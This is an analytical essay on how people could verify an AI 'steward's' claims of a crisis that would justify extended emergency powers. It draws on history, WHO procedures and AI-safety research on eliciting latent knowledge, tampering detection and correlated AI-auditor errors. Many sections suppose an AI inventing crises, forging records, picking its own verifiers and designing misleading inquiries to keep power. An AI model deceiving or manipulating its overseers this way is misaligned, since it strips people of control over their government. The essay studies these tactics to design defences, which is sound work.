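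Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the army and navy departments. They saw secret information and could have exposed him if his war strategy had departed from the public interest. Harry Truman won the support of Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who had been an isolationist, for his policy against the Soviet Union. Bill Clinton had much less credibility in August 1998, when he ordered missile strikes on al-Qaeda three days after admitting to an affair he had denied. Opponents accused him of creating a distraction, although al-Qaeda had just bombed two American embassies.

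A steward could send the clearest signal by reporting a crisis and offering to let someone else have the emergency powers. Suppose stewards would make this offer with 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 18, so people who gave a claim a 21% chance of being true on the steward's word alone would give it an 83% chance after the offer.

That calculation fails if a lying steward would lose nothing by making the offer. The steward might secretly control the chosen successor, or expect the human agency to fail and ask it to return. Some of the other signals that Posner and Vermeule list also work better for presidents than for AIs. Strict liability for abuses would mean little to a system that owns nothing and cannot go to prison. A president may behave well because historians will eventually read the files, but a steward might control those files.

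Every such signal also requires an honest leader to give up some control. Truman had to consult the Republicans and give them influence over policy, and a steward that handed its powers to a slower agency might save fewer people.

### The WHO's four questions and the World Bank's bonds

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, contain a short instrument for deciding which outbreaks to report. Officials answer four questions:

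1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. It must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza. The WHO's Director-General then hears from a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. It does not give the Director-General power to govern anyone.

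In "Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?" (2011), Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested the questions by sending ten invented events to the responsible officials in 193 countries, and 74% replied. For events that an expert panel thought notifiable, typically 82% of the officials agreed with the panel. For the other events, only about half agreed, so false alarms were common. False alarms are tolerable when they only make the WHO look more closely, but a criterion with the same error rate would be a bad way to decide who governs.

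The WHO's emergency declarations have tended to come late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and the Director-General declared an emergency in August, after more than 900 people had died. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and some members complained that they could only say yes or no. The declaration came a week later, after confirmed cases had risen from about 600 to 7,800. Many governments still did little until 11 March, when the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal effect under the regulations at the time. An amendment in force since September 2025 adds a higher level called a pandemic emergency.

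The World Bank tried numbers instead of judgement. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, whose buyers earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The money would then go to poor countries. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died.
- At least 20 of the deaths were in a second country.
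- A statistical test showed that cases were still increasing.

The twelve-week rule alone ruled out any payment for COVID-19 before late March 2020. In mid-April, when about 150,000 people had died worldwide, the firm that did the calculations confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. The bonds and related insurance contracts then paid about $196 million. They paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,000 people, but only a handful in neighbouring Uganda, so it never met the condition for deaths in a second country. A separate cash fund provided some help.

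Politicians could neither make the bonds pay early nor hold back payment to avoid embarrassment, which is the main attraction of a numerical trigger. But the conditions that protected investors from paying for small outbreaks also delayed payment for large ones. The conditions also depended on confirmed cases and deaths, so a government could keep the count down by testing few people, and a steward that ran the laboratories could push it up.

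### AI companies' danger thresholds

AI developers have written their own criteria for when a model's abilities make it too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's policy as of 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar schemes. The company that profits from the model also writes the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result, so the roles that Rome separated are combined here.

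Even so, the companies sometimes acted before they were sure. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 for the biological risks of its ChatGPT agent, and in February 2026 for the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, though it lacked definitive evidence of the danger in both cases.

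The tests became less useful as models improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had scored so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that those tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months.

The companies also changed the consequences. In the same month, Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both decisions may be justified, but a legislature under pressure from a steward would also find plausible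 reasons to change its criteria. Delaying any such change until the current mandate had ended would protect the legislature better.

### Unlisted dangers and gamed numbers

The strongest objection to fixed criteria is that the worst crisis may be one they do not cover. A superintelligence would probably notice dangers its founders had never imagined. If the criteria are rigid, people must either ignore its warnings about those dangers or break their own law, and once they have broken it they may do so again.

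A mandate can include an open category for dangers it doesn't list, with stricter terms. For example, a listed danger might justify sixty days of extra powers after a majority vote, while an unlisted one would justify only two weeks and require a two-thirds vote. The WHO's questions work a little like this. They name four diseases and leave room for anything else that is serious and unusual. The terms have to be stricter because a steward inventing a crisis would prefer the open category, where nobody has agreed in advance on how to test the claim.

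Another problem with numerical criteria is that a steward can aim for them. It might report a false 250th death, cause a real one, or let an outbreak grow from 240 deaths to 250. Independent hospitals can guard against false reports but not against neglect. Keeping the exact number secret would make it harder to aim for, but a dishonest steward might then let more people die to be sure of passing it. A better defence is to cancel the extension if an inquiry finds that the steward contributed to the crisis, though the inquiry might take longer than the extension.

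Ackerman also considers the danger that officials will start using any elaborate emergency procedure for middling crises just because it exists. A clear threshold can have the same effect, since a steward denied powers at 249 deaths has an obvious case for them at 250. This is another reason to treat the criteria as conditions for holding a vote rather than as an entitlement to emergency powers.

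### Tripwires on the steward's conduct

A tripwire is a measurable condition, set in advance, that triggers a fixed response. The threshold of 250 deaths is a tripwire on the crisis. People can also put tripwires on the steward, such as a sensor that stops reporting, an auditor who loses access to records, or an altered log. These are useful because interfering with the check can itself breach the mandate, so verifiers do not have to show that the crisis is false.

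The evidence a tripped wire provides about a crisis depends on what else could have tripped it. Suppose sensors fail during 2% of real epidemics and 30% of invented ones. If an epidemic had a 21% chance of being real, a sensor failure would reduce that chance to less than 2%. But an invasion also destroys equipment, so sensors might fail in 25% of real invasions and 30% of invented ones. A failure would then reduce the same 21% chance only to 18%.

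The response to a tripwire needs to be designed as carefully as the tripwire itself. If one dead sensor automatically suspended the steward, an enemy could disable the steward just before an attack by cutting a cable. A single failure is more safely met with a limited response, such as sending inspectors, copying the records to a separate archive and halting any vote to prolong the steward's powers. The mandate could allow suspension only when several sensors fail at sites that share no power supply or network.

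Some tripwires work only if the steward does not know about them. Computer security teams plant fake passwords that no honest user has reason to try, so any attempt to use one exposes an intruder. A steward might recognise such a trap and avoid it, so leaving the password unused is much weaker evidence of good conduct than using it is of bad conduct.

### People assigned to disagree

Red teams would have orders to find the strongest argument that the claimed danger is false, exaggerated or manageable with more limited powers.

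Experiments on groups give moderate support for appointing a critic in advance. Charles Schwenk's "Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making" (1990) pooled earlier studies and found that people made better decisions when they heard a formal critique of an expert's advice than when they heard the advice alone. But an appointed critic seems to help less than a sincere dissenter. "Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent" (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups with an appointed critic, even when the group knew that the appointed critic believed the argument.

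Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found something similar among 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members agreed at the start looked mainly for information that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The groups worked on ordinary business problems and nobody forged the evidence, so the results are more useful for choosing a red team than for predicting whether it would beat a steward.

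The best-known red team in intelligence work is an example of how that choice can go wrong. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts reassess Soviet forces using the same secret files as the agency's analysts. Critics had some reason to ask for a second opinion, because the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. Most of its members already believed that the agency was too relaxed, and the panel reached the same conclusion.

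Anne Hessing Cahn describes the results in "Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment" (1993). The panel thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without listening for them, but treated the missing evidence as a reason for alarm and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

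The legislature learns nothing from a red team's objection if the team always objects, just as Team B's conclusion was predictable from its membership. The team is useful if it finds something that others can check, such as a hospital on the steward's list that has no patients. A commission would be more useful if it included people who sincerely doubt the claim and some who began by believing it, and if it published the facts they dispute instead of a verdict.

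### Staged crises

Drills can measure how often verifiers are wrong. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results.

Officials could test a crisis commission the same way, by sending it reports of invented epidemics and plots mixed with reports of real ones. They would have to keep the staged data away from the systems that respond to emergencies, since simulated data caused the false American missile alarm of 1979.

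Even if a commission's auditors never failed a drill, it would take about 1,125 drills to establish with 95% confidence that a steward could fool them with no more than one in 376 false alarms, the limit worked out earlier. A human commission that did one drill a week would need more than 21 years. AI auditors could do that many in a day, but they might behave differently if they recognised the drills.

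Deciding who should invent the crises is harder. If people do it, the drills measure how well the commission detects human deception. A copy of the steward could produce better fakes, but it would learn which ones work, and it might hold back its best. Catching its fakes would therefore prove very little, although missing one would prove that the commission can be fooled.

### When a doubtful claim is enough

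After all these checks, a legislature may still be unsure whether the crisis is real. Vermeule (2008) defines a rational legislature as one that updates its estimate of a risk based on the evidence and delegates power accordingly. How high the estimate must be to justify delegation depends on how harmful it would be to delegate power needlessly or to withhold it in a real crisis.

Suppose that ignoring a real crisis is nine times as bad as giving the steward two years of needless power. If the chance that the crisis is real is *p*, refusing has an expected harm of 9*p* and granting has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Granting is better whenever *p* exceeds 10%. So if people think the steward's claim has a 21% chance of being true, the steward can win its extension without offering any evidence.

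In that position, the legislature would grant the powers without an audit, so only an auditor's denial can change its decision. If the auditor confirms 95% of real crises and 10% of false ones, a denial reduces the probability of a real crisis from 21% to about 1.5%, and the legislature should refuse. If the steward can make the auditor confirm 90% of false crises, a denial reduces the probability only to about 12%, and the legislature should still grant the powers.

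The 10% threshold depends on two invented costs, and the mandate's designers can change both.

| Situation | Cost of ignoring a real crisis | Cost of a needless grant | Grant if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years of full powers | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Human agencies could prevent two-thirds of the harm | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| One needless grant in 20 makes the steward's rule permanent, at a cost of 100 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
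| Sixty days of powers instead of two years | 9 | 1/12 | 0.9% |

Keeping capable human emergency services makes refusal less dangerous, so in the second case the claim alone is no longer enough. The third case counts the risk that people never get their government back, but leaves out that risk when the crisis is real. Including it would raise the threshold further.

A sixty-day grant of powers risks so little harm that almost any claim would justify it. Its value comes from the evidence people can collect before it ends. If there is a 21% probability that the crisis is real, refusing has an expected loss of 1.89, and granting two years has an expected loss of 0.79. Granting sixty days and then following the reliable auditor reduces the expected loss to about 0.23, assuming that the short grant holds off the danger in the meantime. Limiting the powers to the affected region or to the laboratories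 involved would further reduce the harm from a mistake.

Twelve sixty-day grants could keep emergency powers in place for nearly two years. If the steward can fool the auditor, each new claim will pass the same low threshold, and the legislature will act reasonably every time it approves one. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal is useful because it does not depend on anybody detecting the deception. It would also end the powers too soon in some real emergencies, so the designers would have to decide how many votes should be enough to block a renewal, given that risk.

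The choice of default also matters. If the steward stays in power until the verifier reaches a verdict, it gains from delay and could overwhelm the verifier with data or dispute its methods until the deadline passes. If its powers lapse, it has a reason to produce evidence early, but an enemy who wants it removed can gain by obstructing the verifier. A compromise is to transfer a few essential powers to a human agency for sixty days while the verifier finishes.

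The mandate could also require the steward to submit any crisis claim and its evidence at least ninety days before the term ends, with an exception for dangers that arise later. A late claim could lead only to the short transfer to the human agency, so a steward that withheld a claim until the final week would gain no extra time in office.

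## The view that no verifier stays independent of a superintelligence

Sensors, rival AIs and written criteria all depend on people to decide where to look and what would count as an answer. Sceptics think this means none of these checks can be relied on, because a superintelligent steward would understand them better than their designers and could get a false crisis past them without breaking into any instrument. Some sceptics hold that every check would fail, while others hold only that nobody could tell whether a check had failed. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it would be nearly as serious a problem for a legislature that has to vote.

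### A diamond behind cameras

Much of the technical case rests on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make an AI report what it knows about things its examiners cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a building that protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's machinery, which is too complicated for people to run. The AI predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

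The search may find a plan that stops a thief, or one that loses the diamond but leaves a convincing fake. People reward plans based on how good the video looks, and they would rate the two videos equally, so the search could find the second plan even if the AI does not want to deceive anyone.

Adding cameras makes a fake harder to arrange, and Christiano and his co-authors think it sensible to install many independent sensors. But they don't rely on sensors alone, for two reasons. How many cameras are enough depends on how capable the AI is, and people might not find out that they had too few. People would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it, while that AI kept searching for plans that fooled the larger set.

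"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI instead. To predict that a camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the AI must somewhere represent the fact that the picture is false. If people could extract that fact from the AI, they would not need to understand how the trick worked. A steward that had invented an epidemic would also know the epidemic was false, since it would have had to work out which hospitals should report patients.

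### Two reporters with the same marks

Engineers could train part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, using simple cases in which people can see what happened. They would hope that the reporter stayed honest in harder cases. But two very different reporters would answer the simple cases perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the AI knows, while a "human simulator" reports what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the person is wrong, and the person would then mark the honest answer as a mistake.

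Staged crises avoid part of this difficulty. Officials who invent an epidemic know it is false even if the crisis commission believes it, so they can penalise a reporter that repeats the commission's belief. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another. They then describe a bad reporter that would still pass by answering as the best possible human investigator would. This reporter would expose every trick a person could invent but miss those that only a superintelligence could invent. Having other AIs teach the investigators would catch more tricks, but the steward might still know things that no assistant could practically explain.

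Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe one plausible way it could fail. They didn't conclude that the problem couldn't be solved, and in December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

Nearly five years later, the main theoretical result is negative. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluators would be wrong about some situation outside the training data, training may produce an AI that says what they would believe in that situation.

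Evaluators' mistakes during training make the problem worse. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, any AI that scores as well as possible will copy it. Suppose evaluators label every foiled plot as real because the police did. An AI that correctly identified a plot as invented would lose marks, so the best-scoring AI would call every plot real.

The theorem shows that an AI can be dishonest even after perfect training, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor any AI over others that perform equally well. Engineers might avoid this problem by inspecting an AI's internal workings, or by making training more likely to produce honest reporters than simulators.

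Bengio and colleagues attempt this with the disinterested predictor described earlier. It distinguishes claims from facts, so people can ask it whether the diamond is in the vault rather than what a witness would say.

Friedl and colleagues say that their result also covers non-agentic predictors of this kind. Their paper is compatible with the one by Bengio and colleagues, and Ward is an author of both. Friedl and colleagues prove that a failure cannot be ruled out, while Bengio and colleagues prove that a dangerous failure is improbable under certain assumptions. The second proof relies on dangerous errors having to be coordinated across many questions, but one simple rule, such as "answer as an observer would", could coordinate them all. The design therefore depends heavily on its labels to keep training from favouring that rule.

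### Detecting falsified measurements

Researchers have also tried to read the answer from an AI's internal activity. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a miniature version of the vault from short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, then lets a "protector" and a "robber" act on the list. Three measurements then test whether anything in the vault is as hard as a diamond, whether anything is as shiny, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and altered code falsifies the other two results.

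The detectors learned from simple programs without tampering and from harder ones that nobody had labelled. Four techniques beat the basic methods on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the correct answers. On stories about an AI that might fake its profits, the best technique helped but was far from perfect. On a test of whether computer code was correct, no technique closed much of the gap.

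In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name such as "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name such as "Bob". Their detectors looked for unusual internal activity that might reveal the faulty rule. Given one normal case and one faulty case, the best detector picked out the faulty one 94% of the time on average in one model, but 79% in another. Scores mostly fell when the researchers used many names instead of two, which suggests that detectors in the two-name test had partly learned to recognise "Alice".

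Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a commission that used several of them would gain less than their number suggests.

The most recent of these tests is also discouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, examined methods for getting true answers on questions that people cannot check. They made the tests more realistic in three ways, all of which would matter in a crisis:

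- Something other than truth stood out in the data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead.
- Nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if real crises were rare.
- Some questions had no definite answer, as with many forecasts of what would happen if a steward left office.

No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly.

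All these experiments used models much smaller than the best of 2026 and tested simple deceptions that researchers had planted. A superintelligence might represent the truth more clearly internally, which would help a detector, or it might learn to hide it. For now, a legislature could treat an alarm from such a detector as a reason to investigate, but not the absence of an alarm as evidence that the steward was honest.

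### When overseers cannot judge performance

Rost reaches a sceptical conclusion without assuming that the steward lies. He follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts. Transparency means that outsiders can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means that the institution must justify itself to somebody, and sanction means that somebody can impose consequences. These three parts work as separate checks on a central bank, as described earlier.

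Suppose a steward keeps airports closed for a year because of an epidemic. It publishes all its calculations, but no legislator can follow them. A committee can summon it to explain the closure, but the members cannot tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good. They can threaten to reduce its powers, but they do not know whether it deserves the penalty, and the steward may know how to evade it. All three checks weaken when overseers cannot judge the steward's performance for themselves.

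Rost distinguishes reasoning that outsiders are not allowed to see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that an expert with access to the method could have understood, but even experts might not understand a superintelligence's reasoning if it were published.

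He acknowledges some of his argument's limits. He assumes a single steward, and writes that several superintelligences with different aims that check one another would change parts of the analysis. He classes accountability as a problem that technical progress might solve, although he suspects that the tendency of its parts to fail together is more fundamental. He also suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results.

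Verifying a crisis is often easier than judging a government. Legislators who cannot tell whether the steward handled an epidemic well can still find out whether hospitals are full. Rost's argument is therefore weak when the steward claims only that a visible danger exists. It is much stronger when the steward claims that it did not contribute to the danger or that no lesser measure would be enough, because to check those claims people must reconstruct what the steward did and what would have happened otherwise.

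In his 2017 paper "What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques", Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a proof is only a proof to some verifier, whether a person, a program or a community. That verifier may be faulty, so another must check it, and so on without end. More effort can make an error less likely but never impossible. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

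Yampolskiy's regress rules out certainty, but a legislature only needs to know whether the chance of a real crisis is above the threshold it has set. The regress is most worrying when the steward contributed to every step, for example if it wrote both the program that checks the proofs and the program that checks the checker. Where people can read a small checking program themselves and run it on old computers, the remaining doubt may be too small to affect a vote.

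### Shaping a verdict without touching a sensor

A steward could win over its verifiers by choosing what they investigate, even if every instrument worked and every report were accurate. After an outbreak, it could pay for excellent studies of how the virus spreads and none of where it came from. The origin could then stay unknown without anyone hiding it.

The steward could also supply the ideas that people use to interpret the evidence. It might introduce a measure called "cascade risk" that predicts power cuts and bank failures better than any measure economists have. After ten years the experts would all have trained on it, and when the steward reported a record level, they would sincerely agree that the country was in danger. Rost points out that only the steward might be able to tell whether such a measure still tracked what people care about.

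Christiano and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which the best model for predicting what the vault's camera shows might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", just as a physicist's list of particles has no entry for "theft". Similarly, a steward's best theory of society might contain nothing that corresponds to the word "emergency" in its mandate. Someone would have to translate between the theory and the law, and perhaps only the steward could. Criteria based on things people can count would avoid this problem but miss dangers that only the new theory can describe.

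Choosing the verifiers may be as effective as bribing them. Suppose that 30% of a country's epidemiologists would find the steward's evidence sufficient and 70% would want more. A steward that advised on appointments could fill a panel of nine entirely from the 30%, and all nine would honestly vote in its favour. If officials drew the panel by lot instead, the chance of a majority for the steward would be about 10%. The steward could still try to persuade each member with arguments suited to them.

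Urgency determines which parts of a claim anyone has time to check. If the vote on an epidemic is in a week, a laboratory will have identified the virus, but investigators who need six months to trace its origin will barely have begun.

### A truthful inquiry that misleads

Economists have worked out how much someone can gain just by designing an inquiry. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report the full results truthfully. The prosecutor gains from making these choices even though the judge knows the prosecutor wants a conviction.

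Their numbers also work for a crisis claim. Suppose the verifiers think there is a 30% chance that the crisis is real, and approve new powers if the chance reaches 50%, so without an inquiry they would refuse. The steward then designs an inquiry that always confirms a real crisis and also confirms three out of seven false ones. It might choose a blood test that reacts to every dangerous new virus but also to some harmless related viruses.

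Out of 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. The inquiry confirms all 30 true claims and 30 of the false ones (70 × 3/7). A confirmed claim therefore has a 50% chance (30/60) of being true, which is just enough for approval. The steward wins 60 of the 100 votes, although everyone knows that only 30 of the claims are true.

| Inquiry | Real crises confirmed (of 30) | False crises confirmed (of 70) | Chance that a confirmed crisis is real | Wrong decisions per 100 claims |
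|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the verifiers always refuse | – | – | – | 30 |
| The steward's design | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30 |
| A perfect inquiry designed by humans | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| An imperfect inquiry designed by humans | 28.5 | 7 | 80% | 8.5 |

The steward's inquiry leaves the number of wrong decisions unchanged, because it replaces 30 crises that the verifiers would have ignored with 30 needless grants of power. A perfect inquiry designed by humans would cut approvals from 60 to 30 and remove every mistake. The bottom row uses the auditors from the earlier example, who confirm 95% of real crises and 10% of false ones. They are far from perfect, but with them the verifiers would make less than a third as many mistakes as with the steward's design.

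Verifiers who must rely on the steward's inquiry can still protect themselves by setting a higher standard of proof. If they approve only when a confirmed crisis is at least 80% likely to be real, the steward's best design confirms all 30 real crises and 7.5 false ones, since 30/37.5 is 80%. The steward wins fewer votes than it would under a lower standard, but a looser inquiry would win none. Verifiers still approve every real crisis, because the steward adjusts its design to meet the stricter standard.

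The example assumes that the verifiers know how often the inquiry confirms false crises. A superintelligence could design an inquiry that confirms them more often than it appears to. If the true rate were six in seven and the verifiers still believed it was three in seven, they would approve 90 claims, and only a third of those claims would describe real crises. So people who let the steward propose an inquiry should at least test it on cases where they know the answer, though the steward may choose one that fails only on cases they would not think to try.

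### How much control is enough

The steward could mislead its verifiers while controlling far less than everything they see, though the sceptical argument often assumes total control. Partial control also has disadvantages for the steward. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a report that an independent institution writes with some probability and its sponsor otherwise dictates, when the audience cannot tell which has happened.

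In their main example, a country's leader asks the central bank for a report that will attract investment from a firm. If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader asks for a vague report. If it is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm is more suspicious, so the leader must ask for a fully informative report to be believed. The firm's expected profit then rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the firm gains more from the extra information than it loses from the interference. If the bank is any less independent, no report can win the largest investment.

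The table applies this reasoning to the crisis example. It assumes that a report controlled by the steward always confirms the crisis, and that the verifiers know how likely the steward is to control the report.

| Chance that the steward controls the report | Approvals per 100 claims, if the steward designs the inquiry | Approvals per 100 claims, if humans design a perfect inquiry |
|---|---|---|
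| 0% | 60 | 30 |
| 10% | 60 | 37 |
| 20% | 60 | 44 |
| 40% | 60 | 58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A steward that designs the inquiry can already get as many approvals as the verifiers' standard allows, so it gains nothing by also controlling the report. If humans design the inquiry, each reduction in the steward's control prevents some false approvals, so even partial independence is worth having.

If the chance that the steward controls the verifiers is above 43%, a confirmation no longer raises the probability of a real crisis to 50%, and the verifiers refuse every request. The steward then gains nothing, but people also lose protection in 30 real crises. Any steward that needs approval, honest or not, therefore has a reason to keep its verifiers believable. This incentive disappears if the verifiers overestimate their own independence, and a steward might find it easier to encourage that mistake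 than to take control openly.

Deception also becomes harder as the number of witnesses grows. Suppose a steward must deceive each witness separately and can do so without exposure 95% of the time. It would fool all of 20 witnesses on 36% of attempts and all of 100 witnesses on fewer than 1%. A more capable steward that succeeded with each witness 99.9% of the time would fool all 100 on 90% of attempts, and people would need about 1,000 witnesses to reduce that to 37%. More witnesses would not help against a common-cause failure.

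Failed deceptions also leave evidence. One technique Roger and colleagues tested learns from cases where the measurements contradict each other, assuming that something has interfered with at least one of them. It outperformed the others on the stories about faked profits. A steward rarely claims a crisis, so investigators would have few such failures to learn from, but one clear failure might be enough to end the steward's rule.

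*Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests leaving some sensors out of the data that an AI learns to predict. This should work best when those sensors have to be faked in a different way from the rest. A steward that had forged every hospital record might still overlook coffin makers' order books. But a superintelligence could probably guess that such books exist, and forging extra coffin orders to match an invented epidemic would be an obvious step for it.

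This requires many separate measurements of the same thing. A comment on the post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* expresses doubt that people can construct them for most important tasks. Whether they can do so for a crisis depends on the danger, since many people would witness an invasion but no one can witness a danger that is only forecast. Outside evidence can also change what the steward discloses. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, when an audience has other information, people with something to gain reveal more in some settings and less in others. Verifiers who add their own sensors may therefore not make the steward more open.

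Even a small risk of exposure can deter a steward that has a lot to lose. If a steward would gain one more term from a false claim but lose nine future terms if exposed, it can expect to lose more than it gains by lying whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. At the end of its final term, the same steward might have no future terms to lose, so deterrence would be weakest when a crisis claim is most useful.

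The founders could offer a retiring steward useful work without political power, or something else it valued, which it would lose if investigators later showed that it had invented a crisis. If the steward valued that retirement at 9 and a successful lie at 10, any chance of exposure above 10% would again be enough to deter it from lying. But the offer would be least effective on a steward that wanted power above all else, the kind people have most reason to fear, because it would put little value on retirement.

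## Experiments on AI auditors and on the people who judge between them

The case for rival auditors depends on how often separate AI systems make the same mistake, and on how often a weaker judge finds the truth when stronger systems argue in front of it. Researchers have measured both, though nobody can yet test a verifier against a superintelligence.

### Programs that failed together

The first careful measurement involved no AI. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the finished programs vote on each answer, which works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other,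 and each wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all 27 ran on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

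Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In their original study, they had accepted that voting might still improve reliability, but warned that calculations assuming independent errors could overstate the improvement.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the trial cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the programs had the same error. The specification asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but they used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

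Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of the reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The worst groups failed 419 times, each time because at least two members were wrong about the same input. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar partial benefit. Groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote every program.

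So a commission with three AI auditors would be fairly well protected against one incompetent auditor, but much less protected against a mistake that AI auditors tend to make.

### Nine AI judges worth two votes

Auditing a crisis claim is more like weighing evidence than writing code, and language models share errors there too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

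Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They could not fully explain it, though harder questions seemed to account for little of it. A commission would naturally want the most capable auditors, but those auditors may be more likely to make the same errors.

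Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. An auditor that resembled the steward might therefore accept the steward's reasoning too readily.

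A weak auditor could also reject an honest steward's true crisis claim. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever it would have got the question wrong itself.

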